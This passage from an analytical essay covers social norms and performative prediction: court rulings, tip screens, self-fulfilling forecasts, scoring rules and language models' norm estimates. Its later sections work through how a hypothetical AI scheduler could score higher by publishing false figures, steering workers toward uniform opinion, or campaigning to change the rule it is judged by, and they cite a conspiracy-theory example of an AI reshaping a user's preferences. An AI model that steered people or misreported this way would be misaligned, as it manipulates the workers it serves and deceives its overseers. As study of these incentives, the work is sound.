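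Their conference slides, *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (Jacobi and Jaeger, 2024), give the design and provisional figures. Jacobi and Jaeger recruited 118 American adults through an online work platform and first asked them to rate 20 police methods from 0 (not at all intrusive) to 100 (extremely intrusive). Fifteen of the methods came from a survey in *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Autonomy in Fourth Amendment Cases* (Slobogin and Schumacher, 1993), which allowed a comparison with answers from about 30 years earlier.

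The two sets of ratings were closely correlated (0.77), but people's ratings had no significant correlation with the Supreme Court's decisions on the same methods. For example, the average rating for reading someone's bank records rose from 71.6 to 86.4, even though the Court had long allowed the police to do this without a warrant. If people took their expectations from rulings, that rating should have fallen. In all but one case where opinion had changed significantly, people now found the method more intrusive.

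The exception was questioning a person on a public pavement for ten minutes, whose rating fell from 69.5 to 46.4. Jacobi and Jaeger suggest that the cause may be *Terry v. Ohio*, the 1968 case that allowed brief stops on suspicion, or that people may have got used to the police stopping pedestrians, but they can't tell which. Familiarity seems the likelier explanation, because *Terry* was decided 25 years before the first survey. Passers-by can see police stops, which were also in the news for years, whereas hardly anyone sees an officer reading bank records. But the 2023 respondents may have differed from the 1993 respondents in ways that also affected the ratings.

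In the second part, the same participants read about eight cases in which police obtained information stored by a new technology. Before rating each case, they learned that 23%, 51%, 74% or 89% of society thought people could reasonably expect privacy there. They expected significantly more privacy when the figure was a majority than when it was 23%. It made no detectable difference whether the majority was 51% or 89%, or whether the researchers gave a number or a phrase such as "an overwhelming majority".

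In this experiment, learning what other people think changed participants' own judgments of what was reasonable, although decades of court decisions had had little effect. People may know or care little about what the law is, whereas a figure about public opinion bears on their normative expectations. The scheduler might therefore be more effective if it said "most of your colleagues think bidding is fair" than if it said "management has decided on bidding". If the result about majorities holds more widely, reporting 51% support would also work about as well as reporting 89%, but the experiment had only 118 participants and could have missed a modest difference.

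Jacobi and Jaeger asked their questions right after giving participants the figures, as the *Riley* researchers did in the final part of their survey, so their experiment can't show whether the effect would last. They still recommend that judges use surveys, because they think relying on judges' intuitions about society is more dangerous than the risk that the public will change its mind to suit the government.

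### Reference prices

In telephone surveys in Toronto and Vancouver, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked 107 people about a hardware store that raises the price of its snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a big snowstorm. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986) reports that 82% called the increase unfair.

Kahneman and colleagues explain such answers with the idea of a *reference transaction*, a precedent that sets the price or wage, and the profit, that people treat as normal. Customers feel entitled to the reference price and accept that the firm is entitled to its reference profit. They therefore object if the store uses a snowstorm to charge each customer $5 more, but not if it passes on higher costs. In one case, 79% of respondents found it acceptable for a grocer to charge 30 cents more for lettuce after the wholesale price rose by 30 cents.

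Kahneman and colleagues write that the reference price serves as the standard "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just". They add that terms people first see as unfair may in time become the reference, because people tend to accept any stable arrangement eventually, at least in the sense that they stop thinking of alternatives to it. If this is right, a seller that can withstand some months of complaints can change the standard by which customers judge it.

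Kahneman and colleagues' surveys give only indirect support for that prediction, because they didn't follow anyone's views over time. The researchers asked some people what fairness required and others what they thought the firm would do, and the answers were similar. They take this partly as a sign that people adapt their idea of fairness to what firms do, but the answers would also be similar if people expected most firms to behave fairly.

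*What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2016) provides better evidence, because its experiment compared people with different histories. Buyers used to high market prices were more likely to regard high prices as fair than buyers used to low ones. Similarly, employees used to high wages were more likely to think low wages unfair. Experience had changed the standard of fairness itself, although this was a standard people applied in an experimental market.

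Surge pricing would be a good test outside the laboratory. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber raise their fares when more people want rides than there are drivers available. This is like the snow-shovel case, but it happens repeatedly, and the experiment suggests that regular riders might come to see high fares as fair. But Kahneman and colleagues make an exception for explicitly temporary terms, which do not become the reference. When an app labels a fare as a surge and riders see the ordinary fare return an hour later, they may continue to treat the ordinary fare as normal and feel each surge as a loss. Continued use of these apps doesn't show that riders accept the fares as fair, since someone who needs to get home may pay a fare that she considers unfair. To find out, researchers would have to ask comparable riders over several years what they thought of the same increase.

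Because of this exception, workers would probably keep judging bidding against seniority if the managers introduced it as a three-month trial. Bidding would be more likely to become their standard of comparison if the scheduler simply began issuing different rosters with no end date.

### Suggested tips on payment screens

Tipping depends on expectations, much as a roster rule does. Nobody has to tip, yet over 97% of people who pay for a New York yellow taxi by card do. At the end of the ride, a screen suggests several percentages, and the passenger can press one or type in another amount. The companies that supply the screens therefore show a suggested standard to every passenger who pays by card.

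*Default Tips* (Haggag and Paci, 2014) analysed more than 13 million rides. It compared rides just either side of a cut-off where the suggested tips changed, so the passengers were otherwise alike. The suggestions had a large effect on tips, but more passengers left no card tip when the suggested amounts were higher. *Asking for Too Much* (Hanna, 2020) found that raising the suggestions by five percentage points added about 57 cents to a tip. Work since *Default Tips*, including *Defaults and Decisions*, asks whether suggestions change what people think they should tip or only what they pay.

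In February 2011 one of the two main suppliers raised its suggested tips from 15%, 20% and 25% to 20%, 25% and 30%. *The Economic Value of Norm Conformity and Menu-Opt-Out Costs* (Donkor, 2021) reports that the average tip rose from 17.45% of the fare in the year before the change to 18.84% in the year after. The share of passengers tipping 15% fell from 30% to 4%, so a norm of tipping 15% appeared to have collapsed within a year.

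Donkor's model suggests a less dramatic explanation. In simplified form, a passenger chooses the tip that costs her least overall, and the cost of a tip is

t × F + θ × (T − t)^α + c

where F is the fare, t the tip as a share of it, and T the share that she herself thinks right. The middle term is the guilt or shame of tipping less than T, and θ and α determine how fast it grows. The last term, c, is the effort of working out and typing in a different tip, which she avoids by pressing a button. Donkor estimates that a tip five points below T feels as bad as losing 32 cents, and that c averages 92 cents.

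Suppose a passenger thinks 15% is the right tip and has an average fare of $11.85. When the 15% button disappears, pressing 20% costs her 59 cents more than typing in 15%, but saves her effort worth 92 cents, so she presses 20%. She tips more even though she still thinks 15% is right. On a $30 fare, pressing 20% would cost her $1.50 more, so she would type in her own tip. Passengers do choose the suggested tips less often as fares rise, and also when the fare is a multiple of $10, which makes percentages easy to work out.

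Donkor also estimated the average of T, the tip that passengers would consider right if money were no object. After the suggested tips increased, the estimate fell by 0.44 percentage points. Donkor says this may have been a backlash by passengers who felt exploited. The estimate rose by 1.28 points when the supplier later added lower buttons, for 10% and 15%.

A later version of the work, Donkor (2026), in *Defaults and Decisions*, estimated passengers' ideals from a survey. It asked 607 people familiar with New York taxis what tip was appropriate, and their answers averaged 17.6%. Two weeks later, 402 of them answered again, with a bonus for coming close to the average answer, and their guesses averaged 18.4%. Donkor treats the second figure as a belief about what others tip, but the bonus rewarded people for guessing what others would answer, so the figure is closer to a normative expectation.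 Both averages are below 20%, the lowest suggestion on the screens for several years. But without a similar survey from before the screens arrived, we can't rule out that people's ideals used to be even lower.

When Donkor fitted the model separately to rides from before and after the 2011 change, the parameters were roughly the same. Donkor reads this as a sign that the suggestions work through effort and discomfort "rather than reshaping preferences". The test is not conclusive, because the model uses the same survey answers for both periods and so assumes that ideals did not change. A more direct comparison comes from 2010, when the two suppliers showed different suggestions and which one a passenger saw depended mostly on which taxi came along. On fares of $15 or more, 12.0% of those who typed in their own tip gave about 15% if the screen had no 15% button, compared with 3.6% if it had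 one. Some passengers evidently kept 15% as their standard. The higher suggestions raised the average tip only from 15.69% to 16.33%, and doubled the share of passengers who left nothing, from 3% to 6%.

A change in habits could still change the norm later. *Frictionless Gratitude* (AlKhazraji and Tolpa, 2026) builds on a model by the economist Ofer Azar, in which each period's norm is the previous period's average tip. By that rule, a screen that raises the average from 17.45% to 18.84% raises the next period's norm to 18.84%, whatever passengers privately think. The rule assumes that people find out what others tip. Taxi passengers mostly don't, which may be why the screens have had so little visible effect on their ideals.

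### Exposure, habit and blame

The *Riley* ruling was in the news for a few days, and its effect on opinion had gone within a year. Tip screens, which passengers see on every ride, affected payments for as long as researchers tracked them. Repetition does not seem to be enough to change people's standards, though. The tip screens seem to have changed what passengers did far more than what they thought right, and police have used bank records for decades without the public becoming more comfortable with it. In the two cases where people's standards do seem to have followed practice, street stops and market prices, they could see the practice for themselves.

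A roster on the wall is more like a market price than a tip, because all 100 workers see it every month, including who got which evenings, and they can't enter a different one. If the scheduler's rosters drifted towards bidding, workers would get the kind of evidence about one another that taxi passengers lack. A private chatbot that nudged each worker separately might change many individual choices without changing the norm much.

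People's reactions also depend on who they think is responsible. They consider the same increase in the price of a shovel unfair when the store is profiting from a storm, but acceptable when the store's own costs have risen. Western University (2026) reports research in Canada which found that tipping prompts that seem out of place can worsen a customer's opinion of the whole service. But AlKhazraji and Tolpa describe a field experiment with 94,571 orders from a laundry app, in which randomly assigned tip suggestions changed how much customers tipped but had little effect on their satisfaction or on whether they came back. Customers may object less when a suggestion adjusts a tip they expected to give than when it asks for one they hadn't thought of.

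A prompt to tip does not create a tipping norm by itself. Uber added tipping to its app in 2017. According to a study that Donkor cites, passengers tipped on only 16% of rides, and about 60% of passengers never tipped. Unlike taxi passengers, they could decide in private after leaving the car, and they were used to a service without tips.

A company can learn what people will tolerate without provoking them. Donkor notes in an early draft that the suppliers of taxi screens tried various tip menus over a few years, then settled on the one that brought in the most tips. A scheduler could adjust its rosters every month in the same way, and a worker who objected to any one roster could point only to a small change.

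Much of the resistance in these cases comes from people who remember an earlier arrangement, and those people gradually leave a workplace. Kahneman and colleagues asked about a photocopying shop that paid its one employee $9 an hour when similar shops had begun to hire at $7. Most respondents (83%) said it was unfair to cut that employee's pay to $7. But if the employee left and the owner hired a replacement at $7, 73% found it acceptable, because the new worker had no claim to the old wage. Workers hired after the scheduler was introduced would likewise have no earlier roster to compare it with, so bidding might seem normal to them from the first day.

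## Predictions of a norm that make themselves true

New workers who need to learn the local rule can easily look at what the scheduler publishes about it. Suppose the scheduler announces every month what share of the 100 workers find bidding fair. This is a *performative prediction*, a prediction that influences the outcome it predicts, because workers who read the figure may change their own views. If the figure then matches the next survey, it may have been accurate when it was published, or workers may have moved toward it after reading it.

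Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review 84 works on predictions that affect the outcomes they predict, and use two examples from hospitals. In the self-fulfilling example, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. In the self-negating example, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, so staff arrange follow-up care and he stays well, which makes the prediction look like a mistake in the records.

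### Whether a public forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. According to the summary in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that a forecast with enough authority and reach makes people act, and that their actions change the outcome it was about. If a trusted institute predicts a glut of wheat, for example, farmers may plant less and prevent the glut. Morgenstern thought this problem affected all predictions about society, but not predictions about nature.

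In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani offered an answer in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts. They accepted that a public prediction can change events, but asked whether some prediction would still be correct after people had reacted to it.

Let q be the share that the scheduler publishes, and R(q) the share of workers who find bidding fair after reading it. R is the *response function*, which gives the outcome that each published prediction produces. A prediction comes true if R(q) = q. The three economists showed that at least one such prediction exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps.

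When the forecast q is a single number from 0 to 1, a short proof shows that at least one forecast equals its outcome, R(q). If the scheduler publishes 0, the gap R(q) − q can't be negative, because no share is below 0. If it publishes 1, the gap can't be positive, because no share is above 1. Since R has no jumps, the gap has none either, so it must equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast matches its outcome. Simon's version used a drawing. Any line drawn from the left side of a square to the right side, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must touch the diagonal.

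*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple case in which behavior does not respond continuously to the forecast. If the forecast share of people who will do something is below one half, everyone does it, and if it is one half or more, nobody does. No forecast comes true, and a forecaster who always publishes the latest result as the next forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Requests for a popular evening off might work a little like this, since workers who hear that hardly anyone wants Friday may all ask for it.

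Norms usually pose less of a problem, because people tend to move towards what they think others accept. If the outcome R never falls as the forecast q rises, a self-fulfilling forecast exists even when R has jumps. The outcome is at or above the forecast when the forecast is 0%, and at or below it when the forecast is 100%. An upward jump can't take the outcome from above the forecast to below it, so the two must be equal somewhere. The threshold cascade among the 100 workers has such jumps, and it has two self-fulfilling forecasts, 10% and 100%.

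The result has limits. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. A forecaster who doesn't know R also can't use the 1954 proofs to find the right number. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) supplies a method that works even when R has jumps in either direction. The forecaster keeps adjusting its predictions in response to past errors, then picks at random one of the prediction rules it has used. Its predictions become correct on average, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. So Morgenstern was too pessimistic about whether public forecasts could be accurate, though several forecasts may be accurate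 and may describe very different norms.

### Three forecasts of the same workplace

Suppose the workers respond to the published share according to

R(q) = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

We can derive this formula by supposing that each worker believes the published figure, imagines asking two random colleagues, and adopts their view if they agree. If they disagree, she imagines asking another pair. The chance that both favour bidding is q² and the chance that both oppose it is (1 − q)², so the chance that she ends up in favour is R(q) = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²). Real workers don't do this, but the formula captures a mild tendency to side with the majority.

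Three forecasts of the share of workers who find bidding fair come true if the scheduler announces them, namely 0, 0.5 and 1. If it announces that nobody finds bidding fair, nobody will. If it announces that everybody does, everybody will, and if it announces an even split, the workers will stay evenly split.

Suppose it publishes 60%, then publishes each new survey result. The next three results are 69%, 84% and 96%. If it starts at 40%, they are 31%, 16% and 4%. Small differences near 50% decide the outcome. After seven rounds, a first report of 51% leads to 99% support for bidding, and a first report of 49% leads to less than 1%. In a workplace of 100, two workers changing their answers could make that difference.

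Honest reporting doesn't avoid the problem. If 30 of the 100 workers find bidding fair and the scheduler reports that figure, the share falls to 16%, then to 3%, then to almost nothing over successive reports. Each figure was correct when the scheduler compiled it but became wrong once the workers read it. An auditor who compared each forecast with the next survey would find errors of 14, 12 and 3 percentage points, and might mistakenly conclude that the scheduler was getting better at estimating the workers' views.

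The scheduler can't use accuracy to choose which norm to report, since a published figure of either 0% or 100% would turn out exactly right. The choice has to rest on something else, such as where opinion stood before the first report or somebody's view of which rule is better. Fybish and Susnjak describe a dispute over this. One view is that performative effects can be put to good use, and another is that forecasters should correct for them. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let values shape a model in ways that undermine its credibility and the second may give up real benefits.

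### Stability, optimality and retraining

Perdomo and colleagues brought these ideas into machine learning, where a forecast usually comes from a model with adjustable parameters, θ. Deploying the model produces a population, written D(θ), with its own characteristics and answers. Developers measure a model's errors with a loss, such as the squared difference between prediction and answer. A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the population that its own deployment produces.

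A model can be the best one in two senses. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the population D(θ) that this model has produced. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the population that the other model would itself produce. A stable model looks best on the data developers have, but to tell whether it is also optimal, they would have to compare all the populations that could have come about, most of which nobody will ever see. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, because nothing the developers observe there challenges the model.

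Developers commonly deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data, fit the best model to them, deploy that one and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the population reacts to the model. If two models differ by a certain amount, the populations they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it bends upwards around the best model, and β is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes. Both γ and β must be positive.

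The theorem holds because the effects of a change shrink with each round. If the developers change the model, the data change by at most ε times as much. The best-fitting model then changes by at most β/γ times the change in the data. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings the models from any two starting points closer together, so all starting points lead to the same model.

With squared error, (y − q)², γ and β are both 2, so γ/β is 1. The condition then requires that raising the published figure by one percentage point always changes the true share by less than one point. A fairly unresponsive workplace, with R(q) = 0.15 + 0.5q and so an ε of 0.5, would satisfy it. If the scheduler there falsely reported 80% support for bidding, retraining would gradually undo the effect, with the following surveys finding 55%, 43% and 36% and support settling at 30%.

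The workers who side with the majority don't satisfy the theorem's condition. Raising the published figure from 50% to 51% raises the resulting figure from 50% to 52%, so near the middle the response is twice as large as the change in the forecast, and ε is 2. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee its conclusion, which is false in this case because 0, 0.5 and 1 are all stable. Retraining still converges, because refitting with squared error amounts to publishing the latest survey, but it goes to 0 or 1 depending on the first report. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never settle in other cases where the condition fails.

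### Learning and steering

Suppose now that the developers score the scheduler on how well it predicts each worker's answer, with 1 for "bidding is fair" and 0 for "it isn't". The scheduler publishes the same figure q for everyone. After publication, its expected squared error per worker is

R(q) × (1 − R(q)) + (R(q) − q)²

The first part comes from disagreement among the workers. The second part is the error in the forecast of the overall share, which is zero at any self-fulfilling value, so the expected loss there is q(1 − q). This is 0.25 at an even split and 0 if all the workers agree. A scheduler can correctly predict that half the workers find bidding fair and still predict individual workers' views badly, because it can't tell which workers are in which half.

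Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into two parts to show how a model can reduce it. *Learning* means fitting the current population well. *Steering* means moving the population to a state in which the model's loss is lower. For a new model θ, when an earlier model φ produced the current population, the division is

performative risk of θ = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)]

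Ordinary machine learning methods are designed to reduce the first term. The term in square brackets is the effect of steering, and it is negative if the population's reaction helps the model. The figures below are for the majority-following workers, starting from an even split.

| Published share | Loss on current answers | Effect of steering | Loss after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
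| 60% | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.34 | −0.26 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

A forecast of 100% is as inaccurate as possible when scored against current answers, but perfectly accurate when scored against answers given after its publication. Optimizing a forecaster for accuracy after deployment therefore rewards it for making opinion uniform. Publishing 0% would score equally well, so the score doesn't favor bidding over seniority.

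This incentive depends on what the developers score. If they compared only the published share with the share in the next survey, the scheduler would do equally well whether the share was 0%, 50% or 100%, and would gain nothing by reducing disagreement. But the usual task in machine learning is to predict individuals.

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster expects to score best by reporting what it believes. Squared error is the standard example. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on such rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, an assumption stated explicitly as early as 1956. When the forecast does affect the outcome, proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions, according to Chan (2022) in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*.

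Treutlein and Hudson show in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* that when several forecasts would come true and the scoring rule treats "yes" and "no" alike, the forecaster always does better with the more extreme one. Rules that treat the answers differently can favour one of them. For example, developers might give the scheduler 1 − (q − y)² points for each worker, then subtract one point whenever the answer is "no". If the scheduler couldn't influence the answers, the subtraction wouldn't change which forecast was best. If it can influence them, it has an incentive to make bidding the norm, because correctly predicting universal support for bidding earns one point per worker, while correctly predicting universal support for seniority earns none.

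Treutlein and Hudson also found that the best-scoring forecast often doesn't come true. The unresponsive workplace, where R(q) = 0.15 + 0.5q, is an example. Its only self-fulfilling forecast is 30%, with a loss of 0.21. If the scheduler publishes 0% instead, 15% of workers still find bidding fair, so the forecast is wrong. But the loss is only 0.15, because the workers now agree with one another more. The single stable point that the retraining theorem guarantees therefore doesn't remove the incentive to steer. The later paper *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that developers can design scoring rules that bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to one that comes true, if there are two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited. It also proves that they can't do this if there are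 more than two outcomes.

Steering can also divide a workforce. We can apply a calculation by Perdomo and colleagues about a biased coin to two groups of workers. Suppose that 60% of recent hires and 40% of long-serving workers would find bidding fair if the scheduler published 50% for both groups, and that each point above or below 50% that it publishes for a group shifts that group's true share by a quarter of a point in the same direction. The forecasts that come true are about 63% and 37%. The forecasts that score best are 70% and 30%, although the true shares would then be 65% and 35%. Publishing them improves the score only slightly, from 0.232 to 0.230, but makes opinion within each group more uniform and widens the gap between the groups.

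Retraining and optimizing are easy to confuse in the example with the majority-following workers, because both lead to unanimity. They lead to different results in an example from Perdomo's 2025 paper, where the true share always ends up one percentage point closer to an even split than the forecast. A scheduler that kept publishing the latest survey result would see its forecast rise from 30% to about 50% over 20 months and stay there, with the highest possible loss of 0.25. One that its developers had optimized for accuracy after deployment would publish 0% or 100%, be wrong by one point and have a loss of 0.01. At 50%, the forecasts would pass practically any statistical test of honesty, and the scheduler would look from the data like a good predictor with no influence on the workers.

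### How well language models predict norm ratings

The scheduler might get its figures from a language model instead of surveying the workers. Such models are good at predicting some norms. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate 37 kinds of behaviour are in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each combination, and its estimates explained 89% of the variation. They were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings were. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did better than at least 96% of participants.

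The comparison favours the models, because only they were trying to predict the average. The participants were giving their own ratings, so anyone with an unusual opinion counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people asked what is appropriate mostly report what they think the shared standard is. That is plausible for belching in church, but much less so for a disputed rule about late shifts, where a worker's personal normative belief may differ from what she thinks her colleagues believe. In a fairer test, people would also guess the average. They might still be less accurate than the models, given how badly the men in Riyadh guessed their neighbours' opinions.

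The models also tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. Participants rated reading in church at 6.43, perhaps because they were thinking of hymn books, while GPT-4.5 rated it at 2.73.

Models do much worse at telling societies apart. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 scenarios from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between the estimated and actual ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Prompting them in local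 languages helped a little. When the prompt did not specify a society, the models' answers were closest, or in one case second closest, to their own estimates for the United States.

If people everywhere relied on these estimates and adjusted to them, societies might become more alike, and the estimates would become more accurate even though the models had learned nothing about other cultures. Nobody has shown that this happens. Workplaces have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a model that can't distinguish Algeria's norms from Saudi Arabia's is unlikely to distinguish one warehouse's norms from another's.

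*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) tested what models expect to happen after someone breaks a norm. The models' answers varied less than people's, and they expected more punishment and intervention, whereas people tended to prefer restraint. If a worker asked such a model how her colleagues would react if she refused a late shift, it might predict a harsher reaction than she would really face, and she might take the shift out of fear. By complying, she would help sustain a rule that her colleagues would barely have enforced.

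All these studies compared the models' predictions with ratings from people who hadn't seen the predictions. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms the predictions were private, so high accuracy in these tests is weak evidence of how accurate the same predictions would be after publication.

### Measured effects of a prediction on behaviour

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four studies with 1,305 participants to test whether people's choices change when they think an AI system has predicted them. In the main task, participants could take both Box A and Box B or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. The contents were already fixed when she chose, so taking both always paid a dollar more. Even so, in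 the second study 42–45% of participants took only Box B when they believed an AI system had made the prediction, compared with 15% when they thought the contents were random.

In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction after each one. The system had no skill, since it predicted the same choice for each person in every round, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. This clearly shows people's responses to a prediction making it more accurate, though faith in AI may explain less of the increase than the title suggests. The improvement came from people for whom the system always predicted "both boxes". They found Box B empty every time, which gave them a good reason to start taking the dollar in Box A as well.

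These choices were private, and Naito and Shirado deliberately left social norms out of the design. The poll in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment and the figures about public opinion in Jacobi and Jaeger's are more like the scheduler's announcements. Jacobi and Jaeger in effect measured a few points on a response function, and their participants seemed to care whether a view had a majority but not how large the majority was. If workers respond like that, R is steep near one half and nearly flat elsewhere. The retraining theorem fails for that kind of response, and reports near 50% would matter most. Jacobi and Jaeger's experiment was too small to establish the function's shape.

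Researchers could test directly whether a forecast changes a norm by giving similar workplaces different forecasts and comparing their workers' later opinions. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) formalizes this approach for detecting performative effects in general.

### Where norms do not fit the model

In their basic model, Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same predictive model at two different times produces the same population, whatever happened in between. This assumption is wrong for a norm. A report of 40% support for bidding would mean something different to workers who had always gone by seniority than to workers who had used bidding for five years and could see it working.

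Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, use a version in which the new population depends on both the forecast and the previous population. Suppose, for example, that each month a fifth of the workers reconsider their views and respond as in R, while the rest keep theirs. Support for bidding starts at 30%, and the scheduler falsely reports 100%. In the model without memory, everyone would immediately support bidding. Here, support rises only to 44%, and it drifts back down if the scheduler's later reports are accurate. But if the scheduler repeats the false report for a second month, support reaches 55%, and accurate reports are then enough to keep raising it toward 100%.

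Rodemann and colleagues also prove that there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it, and illustrate it with German employment records. The more people react to a forecast, the less reliably the forecaster can generalize from a sample to everyone else. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. Managers who tried the scheduler in one friendly department might see its forecasts confirmed there, then find that the rest of the workforce defies them.

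The model also leaves out trust. In it, workers respond to a report of 100% as readily as to one of 60%, but a worker who can name ten colleagues who hate bidding won't believe the higher figure, and she may then distrust the next report as well. A scheduler that used false forecasts to shift opinion would probably have to keep them believable, so R describes its influence better for small exaggerations than for large ones.

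A single published number also leaves out much of what a norm consists of. Reporting how many workers find bidding fair mainly affects normative expectations, while reporting how many use it affects empirical ones. News about wishes and news about behaviour seemed to work in opposite directions in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, so a figure of 30% could have different effects depending on which of the two it measured. The effect also depends on who sees the number. In most machine-learning applications, each person responds to a prediction about herself, such as the interest rate on her own loan. A worker responds to a figure about everyone, partly because she knows that her colleagues have read it. In that respect, the economists' 1950s model of a single public forecast suits norms better than its machine-learning successor.

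Finally, these models predict survey answers, which don't always match what people think. If workers hear every month that nearly everyone finds bidding fair, some may start saying so because they think they are expected to. The scheduler's loss would fall to zero once all 100 gave the same answer, even if some still privately preferred seniority.

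## Why an optimizer may gain by changing the norm it is scored on

A forecaster can improve its score by steering people towards agreement. A scheduler that issues rosters can gain more directly, by getting the workers to accept a rule under which it scores higher.

Suppose the managers award the scheduler points each month for how smoothly the late shifts run, but only if the roster follows a rule that at least half of the 100 workers accept. At the start, 80 workers accept seniority and 30 accept bidding, so at least 10 accept both. A month of seniority earns 1 point. A month of bidding would earn 3 if at least 50 workers accepted it, because workers would keep the evenings they care most about and fewer would call in sick. Bidding earns nothing while only 30 workers accept it.

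The scheduler could comply with the norm by issuing seniority rosters, which would earn it T points over T months. Or it could reshape the norm by issuing bidding rosters and promoting them. Each month of promotion earns no points, but it raises acceptance of bidding by 5 percentage points. After four months, 50 workers accept bidding, and from the fifth month the scheduler earns 3 points a month, or 3(T − 4) in total. Reshaping therefore earns more than complying if T is greater than 6.

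A cascade would shorten the wait. Suppose that once 35 workers accept bidding, enough others follow during the next month to bring acceptance above half. One month of promotion starts the change and a second month completes it, so the total is 3(T − 2). Reshaping then gives the higher total if T is more than 3.

| Months | Complying | Reshaping | Reshaping with a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
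| 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 7 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 30 |

More generally, if the old rule earns a per month, the new one earns b, and the change takes k months that earn nothing, reshaping wins when

T > b × k / (b − a)

If bidding earned only 1.1 points a month, the scheduler would need more than 44 months to make up for the four lean ones. A scheduler that gives less weight to later months may never gain from the change. If it runs indefinitely and weights each month at a fraction d of the month before, reshaping scores higher only if 3d⁴ is more than 1, so d must be above about 0.76. With the cascade, d only has to be above about 0.58.

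Promotion may also lose the scheduler fewer points than this. A scheduler that can talk to workers could argue for bidding while still issuing seniority rosters. It would then earn 1 point a month during the campaign and be ahead from the fifth month even without a cascade.

### Rewards that change along with the person

The usual mathematical model of such choices is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the AI system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays the same throughout, so the model cannot represent a person changing her mind.

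*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process, which adds a person's "cognitive state", θ, to the standard model. This state covers anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world.

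In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the values Bob gives each step at the time it happens. After two steps, leaving him alone has earned 20 and showing him conspiracy theories has earned 0. After three, the totals are 30 and 100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the system scores highest by making Bob a conspiracy theorist.

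Bob as he is now would want the system never to show him such material, even if he were to become a believer. Bob the believer would want to see it always, even if he were to lose his faith. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function that the person could come to have. The late shifts are ambiguous in this sense. By the workers' present standard, the best policy is seniority every month, and by the standard they would hold after the campaign, it is bidding every month. "Follow a rule that the workers accept" does not settle which standard counts. A score that adds up acceptance month by month settles it in favour of whichever standard earns more, provided the scheduler can bring it about. (Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of settling it.)

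They also prove a theorem for problems with two reward functions, no randomness and no way to reverse the change. A system that maximizes evaluations made at the time will have an incentive to cause the change if its horizon is long enough and the average long-run reward available afterward is higher than the best available without the change. With averages of 3 and 1 a month, the initial loss affects only when the system breaks even. Ten months without reward would delay that to month 15, and forty would delay it to month 60.

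The condition that the change can't be reversed is the most doubtful for a norm, because the workers might return to seniority. The scheduler would then have to repeat its campaign.

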